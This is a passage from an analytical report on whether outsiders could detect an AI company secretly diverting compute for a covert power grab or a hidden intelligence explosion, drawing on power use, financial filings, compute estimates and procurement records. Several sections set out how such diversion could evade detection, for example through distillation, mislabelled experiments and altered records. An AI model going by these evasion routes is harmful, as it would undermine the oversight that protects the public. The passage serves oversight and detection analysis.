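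Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying chip activity by power use would probably be difficult if a determined state tried to cheat. The simulations give reason for more optimism, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, and their software would also react to other machinery with a similar cycle. For now, a utility with fast sensors might be able to recognize a large training run, but the public doesn't have the data to try. Even a perfect test would miss a group that only wanted to run a finished model, because secret inference would look like the inference the company sells.

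### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A company that generates its own electricity doesn't need a utility, which could notice how much it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a fairly easy way to defeat power monitoring. But gas turbines are hot, loud and polluting, and at two xAI sites outsiders could also use these side effects to check what the company was running.

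The first site is Colossus, xAI's Memphis data center, which began operating in June 2024. Critics photographed its turbines from an airplane, and on April 9, 2025, local groups told the county health department that the photographs showed 35 turbines, nearly twice as many as outsiders had known about. The turbines had a combined capacity of 422 MW, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025). At 1.6 kW per chip, including cooling, that could power about 260,000 H100s, so outsiders could also use the photographs to estimate roughly how much compute the site could support. xAI had no air permit at the time and had applied for one covering 15 turbines.

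The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, responded that xAI had told him only 15 turbines were running. Days later, the critics flew over again with a thermal camera and found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025). The public heard xAI's figure only through Young, and the images were taken on a later day, but it seems unlikely that xAI started 18 more turbines in between.

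xAI's defenders argued that the turbines were legal because they were temporary. Willison (2025), in *12th June 2025*, quotes a speaker at a webinar who said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that turbines would leave over the next two months now that the site had grid power, though about half would stay until a second substation was ready. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. Exposure had come about ten months after the data center started up, and the permit took another three.

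By then xAI was preparing a larger gas plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data center, Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state regulator told the company it would need no permits there, because the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. Public records show that at least 18 of the first 27 turbines had been in use since November. On January 15, 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency restated its view that such turbines need permits.

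Nearly two weeks later, a reporter for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* flew a thermal drone over the plant. Outside experts who studied the images concluded that at least 15 turbines were running. xAI did not respond to requests for comment. The state regulator replied that its exemption still applied.

The flight had taken months to prepare. Gillies describes in *Inside the reporting* how the reporter Evan Simon first had to get a drone license and find a legal place to take off. Trees and fences hid most of the plant from the ground, but a resident across the road offered her backyard. A winter storm then delayed the trip by about a week. The images showed how many turbines were hot, and emails between xAI's consultants and the regulator, which Floodlight had requested as public records, confirmed the total of 27.

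Records later gave a better count of new turbines than pictures did. Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reported that in May 2026 opponents of the plant believed it had 33 turbines, but the regulator put the number at 46. xAI had installed 19 of them between late March and early May, according to emails described in Taft (2026), *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says*, reported that the opponents counted at least 57 a month later.

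The official response was slow and divided. On March 10, 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for dozens of turbines at the site, despite objections from the NAACP, a civil rights organization (NAACP, 2026). The NAACP sued in April over turbines that it said had no permit, and the US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed. On October 30, a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling came nine months after the drone flight and almost a year after the first recorded use, and the number of turbines had more than doubled in the meantime.

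Both cases are consistent with a company wanting to run its chips before the grid could power them, and nothing in either suggests a plan to seize power. Other data center developers are building gas plants too, so on-site turbines are weak evidence of such a plan.

### When chips change jobs

xAI's opponents had new machinery to count, whereas diversion adds none. The meter may not register it either, because training and inference draw comparable amounts of power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. The servers of 20,000 diverted H100s would use about 20 MW before and about 20 MW afterwards.

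The change would be larger if the chips had been idle. The same review puts idle power at 20 to 25 percent of full load, so bringing 20,000 idle H100s to full load would add about 15 MW. On a hypothetical 1,000 MW campus, that is 1.5 percent, and ordinary changes in customer demand could easily be larger.

A utility might notice a change in the site's daily pattern of electricity use. If the group ran its project mainly at night, when customers need fewer chips, the site's load would become flatter. But the load would also become flatter if the company used those hours for training or sold discounted overnight processing, and any business with billions of dollars' worth of chips has good reason to keep them busy.

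## Estimating how a company uses the compute it already has

A power meter cannot distinguish a secret project from ordinary work, so an outsider looking for diversion might try bookkeeping instead. The idea is to estimate how much compute a company has, subtract the uses that outsiders know about, and look at what remains:

residual = total compute − inference for customers − known training runs

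An unusually large residual could mean the company is using chips for something it has not declared. But all three terms on the right are estimates, and an honest company has a large residual too.

### How much compute the company has

The most detailed public estimates of the total come from AI Chip Users, a set of models that Epoch AI launched in September 2026 for five American developers. Of the five, only OpenAI has published its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI gave 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025.

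Epoch AI adjusts OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure before converting it to a quantity of chips. OpenAI seems to have rounded the figure, so the true number could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. The model also includes a 10 percent chance that the figure covers whole facilities, including cooling, in which case the computing equipment draws less. With a further allowance for errors in OpenAI's number, the median estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90 percent interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

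Epoch AI then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, which gives 688 H100e per megawatt. A newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives about 1,210 per megawatt, so a mistake about the mix can change the result a good deal. Epoch AI runs the whole calculation many times, each time drawing a different value from each range. The median result is 1.74 million H100e, and 90 percent of the results lie between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

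Epoch AI checks this against money:

compute = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

For example, it estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives about 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the same method gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million, which is close to the estimate from power. The two methods agreed less well for OpenAI a year earlier, when power gave 384,000 H100e and spending gave 506,000, a difference of 122,000.

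The other four developers have disclosed less about their power use, and Epoch AI has to rely on more varied evidence.

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity it published |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
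| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two campuses |

Anthropic's figure comes mainly from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, and the memo is hard to reconcile with reported spending. By its figures, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Without the leak, outsiders could still get a lower bound from individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus held 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that a site in Mississippi probably added up to 200,000 more.

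At Google and Meta, even the AI lab's total compute depends on an internal decision, because the lab shares its parent's chips with other businesses. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind had between a third and two thirds of Google's working AI chips. A Google executive could move chips to DeepMind from the systems that choose advertisements, and to notice, an outsider would have to detect a change in DeepMind's share, which nobody publishes.

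A developer's total compute can also change quickly without any construction. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, so those chips then belonged in Anthropic's total.

### How much of it serves customers

Outsiders cannot count the questions customers ask a model or measure the compute each answer takes, so analysts again work from financial figures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly half of its 2025 compute budget on R&D. If the other half went to serving customers, that inference used about 870,000 H100e.

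For Anthropic, Epoch AI used figures that the news outlet The Information had reported. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI takes to be all of its R&D compute. Revenue was $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40 percent, meaning that 60 percent of revenue went on providing the service:

$4.5 billion × 0.60 = $2.7 billion

Epoch AI treats this as the cost of inference. The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same outlet reported the bill and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative."

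A second difficulty is that many customers use a company's models through another company's cloud. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines, and Epoch AI thinks this could take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet of 1.74 million H100e, or about 435,000 H100e. Microsoft's machines probably aren't included in the fleet figure. An outsider who counted all users of OpenAI's models, but only OpenAI's machines, would therefore overestimate how many of those machines were serving customers. That error alone could hide a diversion of several hundred thousand H100e.

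The number of chips needed to serve a given amount of customer use also changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. By these figures, one H100e could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. An analyst who used the previous year's ratio would far overestimate how many chips were needed to serve customers.

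Finally, the total includes idle chips, so these end up in the residual alongside any secret project.

### How much goes into known models

The last term is training. If outsiders know how many operations a training run took, they can estimate its cost, as Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, do for three companies:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

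Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for most training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 operations on the chips they consider would therefore cost between $12 million and $56 million.

This uncertainty matters less than one might expect, because final training runs, the ones that produce released models, account for a small part of R&D compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026, spent 22.6 and 12.3 percent of theirs on final runs. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

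Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than operations performed. Experiments often leave chips idle, so their share of operations is probably lower than their share of spending. But spending is arguably the better measure for the subtraction, because someone still has to account for idle chips.

### What remains after the subtraction

Suppose that OpenAI's final training runs took the same tenth of R&D compute in 2025 as in 2024. The subtraction then gives:

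1.74 million − 0.87 million − 0.09 million = 0.78 million H100e

That is 45 percent of the fleet. The same assumption leaves about $3.7 billion of Anthropic's $6.8 billion, or 54 percent, unexplained. Neither result is suspicious, because AI companies do a great deal of research that never leads directly to a product. An outsider should expect to find about half of the compute unexplained.

The errors make matters worse. When independent estimates are subtracted from one another, their errors accumulate, roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. Half the width of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI is 0.47 million H100e. If an analyst could be wrong by 0.2 million about customers and 0.05 million about training, both of which are optimistic guesses, the error in the residual would be:

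√(0.47² + 0.20² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.51 million H100e

So the residual could be as low as 0.27 million or as high as 1.29 million.

If a small group secretly diverted 10 percent of a fleet this size, it would have about 174,000 H100e. That is only roughly a third of the error in the residual, but it would be enough for several training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, since Epoch AI notes that a million H100e could support dozens. If the group kept this compute in a separate data center, the site would be about 17 times the size at which analysts can mostly detect one from above.

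Better estimates would help only if the group took the chips from customers or from a known training run. The estimate for that use would then fall while the total stayed the same, so the residual would grow. If the group took them from experiments, the residual would not change, because it already included them. In principle, executives could move most of the 780,000 H100e to a secret project without changing the residual. Outsiders would be more likely to notice that the company had stopped producing things such as new models.

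Comparing one year with the next doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary changes in how a company uses its compute may be much larger than a diversion of 10 percent. If OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 came out of the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud compute, research took nearly three quarters of the total that year, against about half in 2025. The company would have moved almost a quarter of its compute budget away from research within a year, presumably because it had more customers.

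The quantities are also growing. Epoch AI's estimates by developer still end with 2025, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that this could mean around four times as much computing power. A tenth of the fleet would then be about 700,000 H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire residual a year earlier.

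### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic's financial filings offer an alternative to leaks and guesses, but they report compute and infrastructure as a single expense. The company published its prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026 and added third-quarter results on November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's analysis of the updated prospectus, puts the third quarter alone at $9.86 billion.

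That expense covers both the machines that serve customers and the machines that do research, without separating them. The official figure for 2025 is therefore less useful than the leaked ones for finding a diversion, though it is more reliable.

Anthropic also reports how much revenue it earns per dollar of compute. An outsider could watch this ratio, since diverted chips cost money but bring in none. However, the ratio has also changed a lot for ordinary reasons, rising from just under 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). A company could have diverted a large share of its chips during those months and still have reported a sharp rise.

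In the third quarter the ratio fell again, to about $1.72, as compute costs rose 77 percent and revenue rose 47 percent. If compute costs had grown only as fast as revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion, or 17 percent, less on compute. A suspicious analyst using this measure alone would have had more reason for alarm than a 10 percent diversion would normally give.

Anthropic's explanation was that it had bought $5.0 billion worth of computing capacity through short-term deals, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also cut prices and given discounts, which lowered revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. This is plausible while AI companies are competing for chips. But an outsider would need to know what Anthropic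 paid for each chip to work out how much of the extra money bought extra chips.

Compute prices vary a lot. A survey from August 2025 implies about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for long contracts. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for chips that Epoch AI thinks amount to around 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's $5.0 billion would rent roughly 500,000 H100e for a quarter at $4.50 an hour, or 1.5 million at $1.50. The spending method worked well for OpenAI in 2025, but it could easily fail when a company buys much of its compute in a hurry.

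Cloud suppliers know more than investors do. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it chips and also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and its compute needs. But no supplier would see everything. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic has built to distribute its work among several clouds and four families of chips. Amazon might notice that the chips it rents to Anthropic were doing different work without knowing whether the old work had stopped or moved to Google.

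### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, argues that a company could go through one in secret. The company might do this for reasons other than seizing power, such as fear of theft by a foreign state, a race with competitors, or a government that would shut it down or nationalize it. But a group that wanted power could use the same secrecy to gain capabilities that nobody else had.

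Like Forethought, the essay argues that AI systems could replace most of the staff, in response to the usual objection that too many people would know. It adds that the company could monitor these systems completely, erase their memories, and move human researchers to other teams to avoid a conspicuous wave of departures. New construction might not reveal the project either, because most of the data centers would already exist when the explosion began, and those running powerful internal agents would look much like those serving weaker models to the public.

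Outsiders might notice that a company had far more inference compute than its public models could need. The essay mostly dismisses this possibility, because the public would need to know both how much compute each model takes and how much people use it. A company with a secret lead could also satisfy customers with a small model that was as good as its competitors' large ones but took less compute to run, leaving most of its inference compute free for internal use. It could make such a model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Alternatively, it could announce that its best model was misbehaving and not ready for release.

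The figures for OpenAI's fleet support the essay on this point. Serving customers took about 870,000 H100e. If a new public model needed a fifth less compute for the same work, it would free 174,000 H100e, as much as the 10 percent diversion. AI companies regularly reduce the compute their models need, so outsiders would have no reason to find this strange. They would see the same product at the same price, or perhaps a slightly lower one.

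The disguise is weaker at the beginning, though, because a company can offer an unusually good small model only if it is already ahead. Before the secret research has succeeded, taking a large part of the inference compute would mean slower service or worse answers, and customers could move to a rival. A group inside a company would do better to start with the research compute, where it would not need a disguise.

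Money would be less of an obstacle now than when the essay appeared. The essay's middling estimate was that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and it discussed at some length how a company could raise that much without showing investors its best work. Anthropic now spends almost $10 billion on compute in a single quarter. At that rate, half of its compute for about six months would cost $10 billion, with no new fundraising needed. The upper end of the range would still be very hard to hide inside an existing budget.

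The essay considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning." Some of its reasons for doubt are unrelated to chips. For example, companies may need feedback from many customers to train good models, and employees may reveal the secret.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In one known case, outsiders had a public promise to compare with a company's use of compute. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to this work over the next four years.

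In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that its compute had never come close to 20 percent and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A few days earlier Jan Leike, who had led the team and had just resigned, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. By then OpenAI was breaking up the team.

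This was the reverse of diversion, since chips had failed to reach a declared purpose. Outside analysts face much the same problem in both cases, and this one should have been easier because the company had named both the purpose and the percentage. Yet no outsider had measured the shortfall, and it became public through insiders.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 20,000, although "secured" might also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. By the end of 2025, 20,000 H100e was little more than 1 percent of its fleet. The pledge also didn't specify whether the team should get its share at once or gradually, so even complete accounts for the first year might not have settled whether OpenAI was breaking the pledge.

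### Disclosures that would reduce the uncertainty

If a company regularly reported how many H100e it uses for customers, final training runs and other research, most of the estimation error would disappear. The figures would not show what the other research consists of, and a diversion is easiest to hide there. To find that out, somebody outside the group has to learn what individual projects are doing.

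California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is a small step in this direction. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Officials could learn from them that a company was relying on a powerful unreleased model, and perhaps what it was using the model for. But the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so independent analysts would not see them, and it doesn't require companies to state how many chips each use takes.

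The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits a covert power grab poorly. It covers models that help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's or user's control. A system that carried out an executive's secret orders would be under human control. The company also writes the summary itself. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which would do little to deter people who expected to control the government.

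Outside auditors could learn much more. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that on December 3 the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors' ability to detect diversion will depend on whether they are allowed to examine the records of which jobs ran on which chips.

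With such records, an auditor would not have to review everything. Suppose that 174,000 of the 780,000 unexplained H100e belonged to a secret project. If the auditor picked ten chip-hours at random from the unexplained part and investigated each, the chance of missing the project every time would be:

(1 − 174/780)^10 ≈ 8 percent

For a project of 20,000 H100e, an auditor would need about 115 picks to bring that chance down to 5 percent, which is still manageable. This assumes that the records are complete and that the auditor recognizes the project on seeing it. Executives who can override security controls might be able to alter the records. They could also label the work as a routine experiment, and the auditor would then have to read what the AI systems had been asked to do, which a company may refuse to show outsiders.

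## Purchases, contracts and financial flows

Executives who may be able to alter their own company's records can't easily alter those of its suppliers. A secret order for chips leaves an invoice with the seller, and perhaps a loan agreement with a bank, a lease with a landlord and a declaration at customs. Most of these documents stay private, and outsiders usually see one only if a law makes it public or the sum is large enough to matter to another company's investors.

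### Where the world's AI chips went

Chips are easier to follow than most goods because so few companies make them. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using chipmakers' reported sales, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. In the results Koopmanschap and Barten cite, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group, leaving about 3.36 million without an identified owner.

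Epoch AI estimates the shares of the largest owners and puts the remaining 3.36 million chips under "Other." It says the most important owners in this category are probably smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. The largest of them, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data center capacity. At 1.6 kW per H100, including cooling, that is enough for about 530,000 chips, or nearly a sixth of the category. Other owners include national laboratories, ordinary businesses, and projects backed by non-U.S. governments.

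Analysts could probably trace much of the remainder too. That would leave about a million chips, the number Koopmanschap and Barten use as their ceiling for a hidden cluster. Most of these probably belong to buyers too small for anyone to have studied. A cluster of 20,000 chips could easily be among them, though the existence of untraced chips is not evidence of a plot.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a determined buyer can obtain in secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls, though the number is very uncertain. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply millions of chips. Executives at an American AI company could buy chips legally, but they would have to explain the purchases to their own finance department.

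For a plot inside an AI company, the chips that analysts have traced matter at least as much as the ones they haven't. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. If Anthropic's executives ran a secret project on 20,000 chips rented from Amazon, the dataset would correctly list those chips as Amazon's.

People who design checks for international AI agreements don't rely much on such evidence either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main ways to check how a country uses its chips, including security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and interviews with staff. It treats open-source information and satellite images as less robust supplements.

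### A contract in the seller's prospectus

On May 20, 2026, SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier that year, published a prospectus for its stock market listing. SpaceX disclosed in it that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay less in May and June 2026, while the capacity was still growing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion.

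Anthropic had not yet published its own prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The public version appeared on October 26, so anyone who read only Anthropic's filings would have learned about the SpaceX contract 159 days after SpaceX disclosed it. By then, Forlini reports, Anthropic had made a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

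SpaceX could hardly have left the contract out. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, its AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the whole company had $4,694 million. The contract would bring in $3,750 million a quarter:

3,750 ÷ 818 ≈ 4.6 times the revenue of the AI business

3,750 ÷ 4,694 ≈ 80 percent of the revenue of the whole company

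Anyone thinking of buying SpaceX shares needed to know about the contract. Amazon or Google could have reported the same contract only as part of its total for all cloud customers. A group trying to hide a purchase would therefore do better to use a very large supplier, or a private one that isn't selling shares to the public.

The disclosure is also misleading about how much Anthropic is bound to spend. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is committed to only about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion. SpaceX's investors also did not need to know what Anthropic would do with the chips.

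In its annual report for the year ending January 2026, Nvidia said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but gave no figure. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often make such disclosures when a customer accounts for 10 percent of revenue, but Nvidia's wording does not show whether the company had reached that level.

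Lenders may know more than sellers because they want to be sure they will be repaid. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes a loan of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging in the spring of 2026. A special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold particular assets, would use the money to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would presumably learn where the chips were going and how much Anthropic would pay for them. The public learned of the deal through press reports, so the information was partly leaked.

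In the United States, lenders who take equipment as security usually file a public notice with a state government, naming the borrower and describing the equipment. But when a special-purpose vehicle borrows the money, its name goes on the notice, and an analyst still has to find out who uses the equipment.

A large AI company has many such counterparties. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists amounts from Anthropic's draft prospectus: $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's, up to $86 billion for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and more than $160 billion for chips from Broadcom. Each of these companies has records of its own dealings with Anthropic but doesn't need to know about the others' dealings.

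### How late the accounts arrive

In its amended prospectus of November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that was due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About $213.8 billion came with a right to cancel or depended on conditions, such as a partner first raising money or getting regulatory approval, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026) by the Chinese business journalist 吕.

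A secret purchase could easily go unnoticed in sums of this size. At $2 per H100e-hour, renting 20,000 H100e for a year costs:

20,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $350 million

That is half a percent of what Anthropic must pay in the next 12 months. Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in a further amendment on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The increase over eight days would pay for the 20,000 H100e for more than 15 years.

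Comparing one quarter with the next would do little to reveal hidden spending when the total is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 41 percent a quarter. If a group added 5 percent to one quarter's spending for its own purposes, the total would rise by 48 percent instead of 41, and investors would probably attribute the difference to strong demand.

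Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so it now has to publish accounts regularly. American companies usually have 40 or 45 days after a quarter ends to file its accounts. A purchase on the first day of a quarter may therefore stay out of public accounts for about 137 days, and one on the last day for 45. Companies must report some major contracts within four business days, but contracts in the ordinary course of business are mostly exempt, and buying compute is ordinary business for an AI company.

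How much a delay of four and a half months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. 吕 reports that Anthropic's filing includes a new warning, based on internal estimates, that future models may soon speed up AI progress enough for one year to bring as much as two years did between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic has not concluded that any existing model has reached this threshold. At that speed, a delay of 137 days would cover about nine months of progress at the old pace. A group could buy compute, use it and have a much better model before the purchase appeared in anyone's accounts.

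### The planned data centers in Xinjiang

Public documents can also reveal a purchase before it happens. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on plans to equip Chinese data centers with Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from sale to China. Its reporters read investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and used satellite images to look for construction. They found plans for more than 115,000 of the chips in about three dozen data centers in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, most of them meant for a single compound in Xinjiang.

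Satellite images could show construction in the desert, but not which chips the buildings were for. The documents named the chips, because a tender has to specify what bidders would supply. They also covered sites that would be hard to pick out from above. If the chips were spread evenly, each data center would have about 3,200 and use about 5 MW, including cooling, half the 10 MW at which analysts can usually recognize one. The main compound would be much larger, so it would be easier to find.

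Bloomberg could not confirm that the companies had obtained the chips or find out how they would get them. Two former US officials told its reporters that there were perhaps 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in all of China, far too few for these plans. Grunewald and Fist think smugglers brought in four times that many in 2024 alone. The investigation therefore produced good evidence of what the companies intended and some evidence of construction, but it did not establish whether the data centers would ever have the planned computing power.

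It was also an easier case than a covert power grab would be. The Chinese companies had a reason to hide the chips from the American government, but they needed approval and bids at home, so they put their plans in documents others could read. By contrast, a few executives at a private AI company can order equipment without a public tender.

### Weapons, guards and political money

Purchases more directly useful for exerting force or political control should be more informative, since an AI company has less everyday use for drones than for chips. The relevant American records vary widely in how much they cover and how soon they appear.

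| Activity | Public record in the United States | Typical delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing drones or robots | Manifests of sea cargo, which data companies resell | Days to weeks | Air freight; importers who ask to have their names withheld |
| Buying drones or robots at home | No general register of purchases | None available | Almost everything |
| Hiring armed guards | State licenses for security companies | Varies by state | Who the client is |
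| Selling to the government | Federal spending database | Days, or 90 days for the Defense Department | Classified contracts |
| Lobbying | Quarterly reports to Congress | 20 days after the quarter ends | What lobbyists said and to whom |
| Campaign donations | Reports to the Federal Election Commission | From a day to about seven months | Nonprofits that don't name their donors |

Customs records are most useful for tracking heavy goods. A container of robots shipped by sea could appear in a commercial database within weeks, with the names of the sender and recipient. AI chips usually come by air, though, and the United States does not publish air cargo manifests.

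Government contracts matter because selling a secretly loyal AI system to an army is one possible way to turn covert control of that system into power. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Outsiders could see that these companies were entering military work, but not which decisions their models would later influence. Because four competitors got similar contracts at the same time, such a contract is very weak evidence of any one company's intentions.

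Political spending is even more common. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million to spend on elections. AI companies have commercial reasons to want friendly lawmakers, but a group that wanted to weaken oversight before taking power might spend money in much the same way, perhaps through the same committees. Disclosure can also be slow. Committees must report last-minute election advertising within a day, but in a year without federal elections, a donation made in January may not appear until the end of July.

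A company can have innocent reasons for spending heavily on security. Meta has reported spending more than $20 million a year to protect its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who is a public figure and receives threats. A private force for a coup might have more people than a bodyguard team, heavier equipment, or training unrelated to protecting anyone. An annual figure in a report to shareholders would not show these differences, and it could appear more than a year after the first payment.

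Filings also show who formally controls a company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was considering shares with extra votes, which would give its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his cofounders more control than their stakes alone would. Such shares are common at technology companies. Smalera notes that Anthropic also has a trust whose five members have no financial interest in the company and will eventually elect a majority of its board. An unexplained attempt to remove a check like this trust might be a better warning than a large purchase, although a plotter who already ran the company day to day might see no need to change its formal structure.

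### Stock prices before secret coups

The economists Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu found in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011) that financial markets reacted to secret plans to overthrow governments before the public knew about them. They studied US-backed attempts to remove governments during the Cold War, including those in Iran, Guatemala, Cuba and Chile. The governments of these countries had nationalized property belonging to multinational companies, which could hope to get it back if the governments fell.

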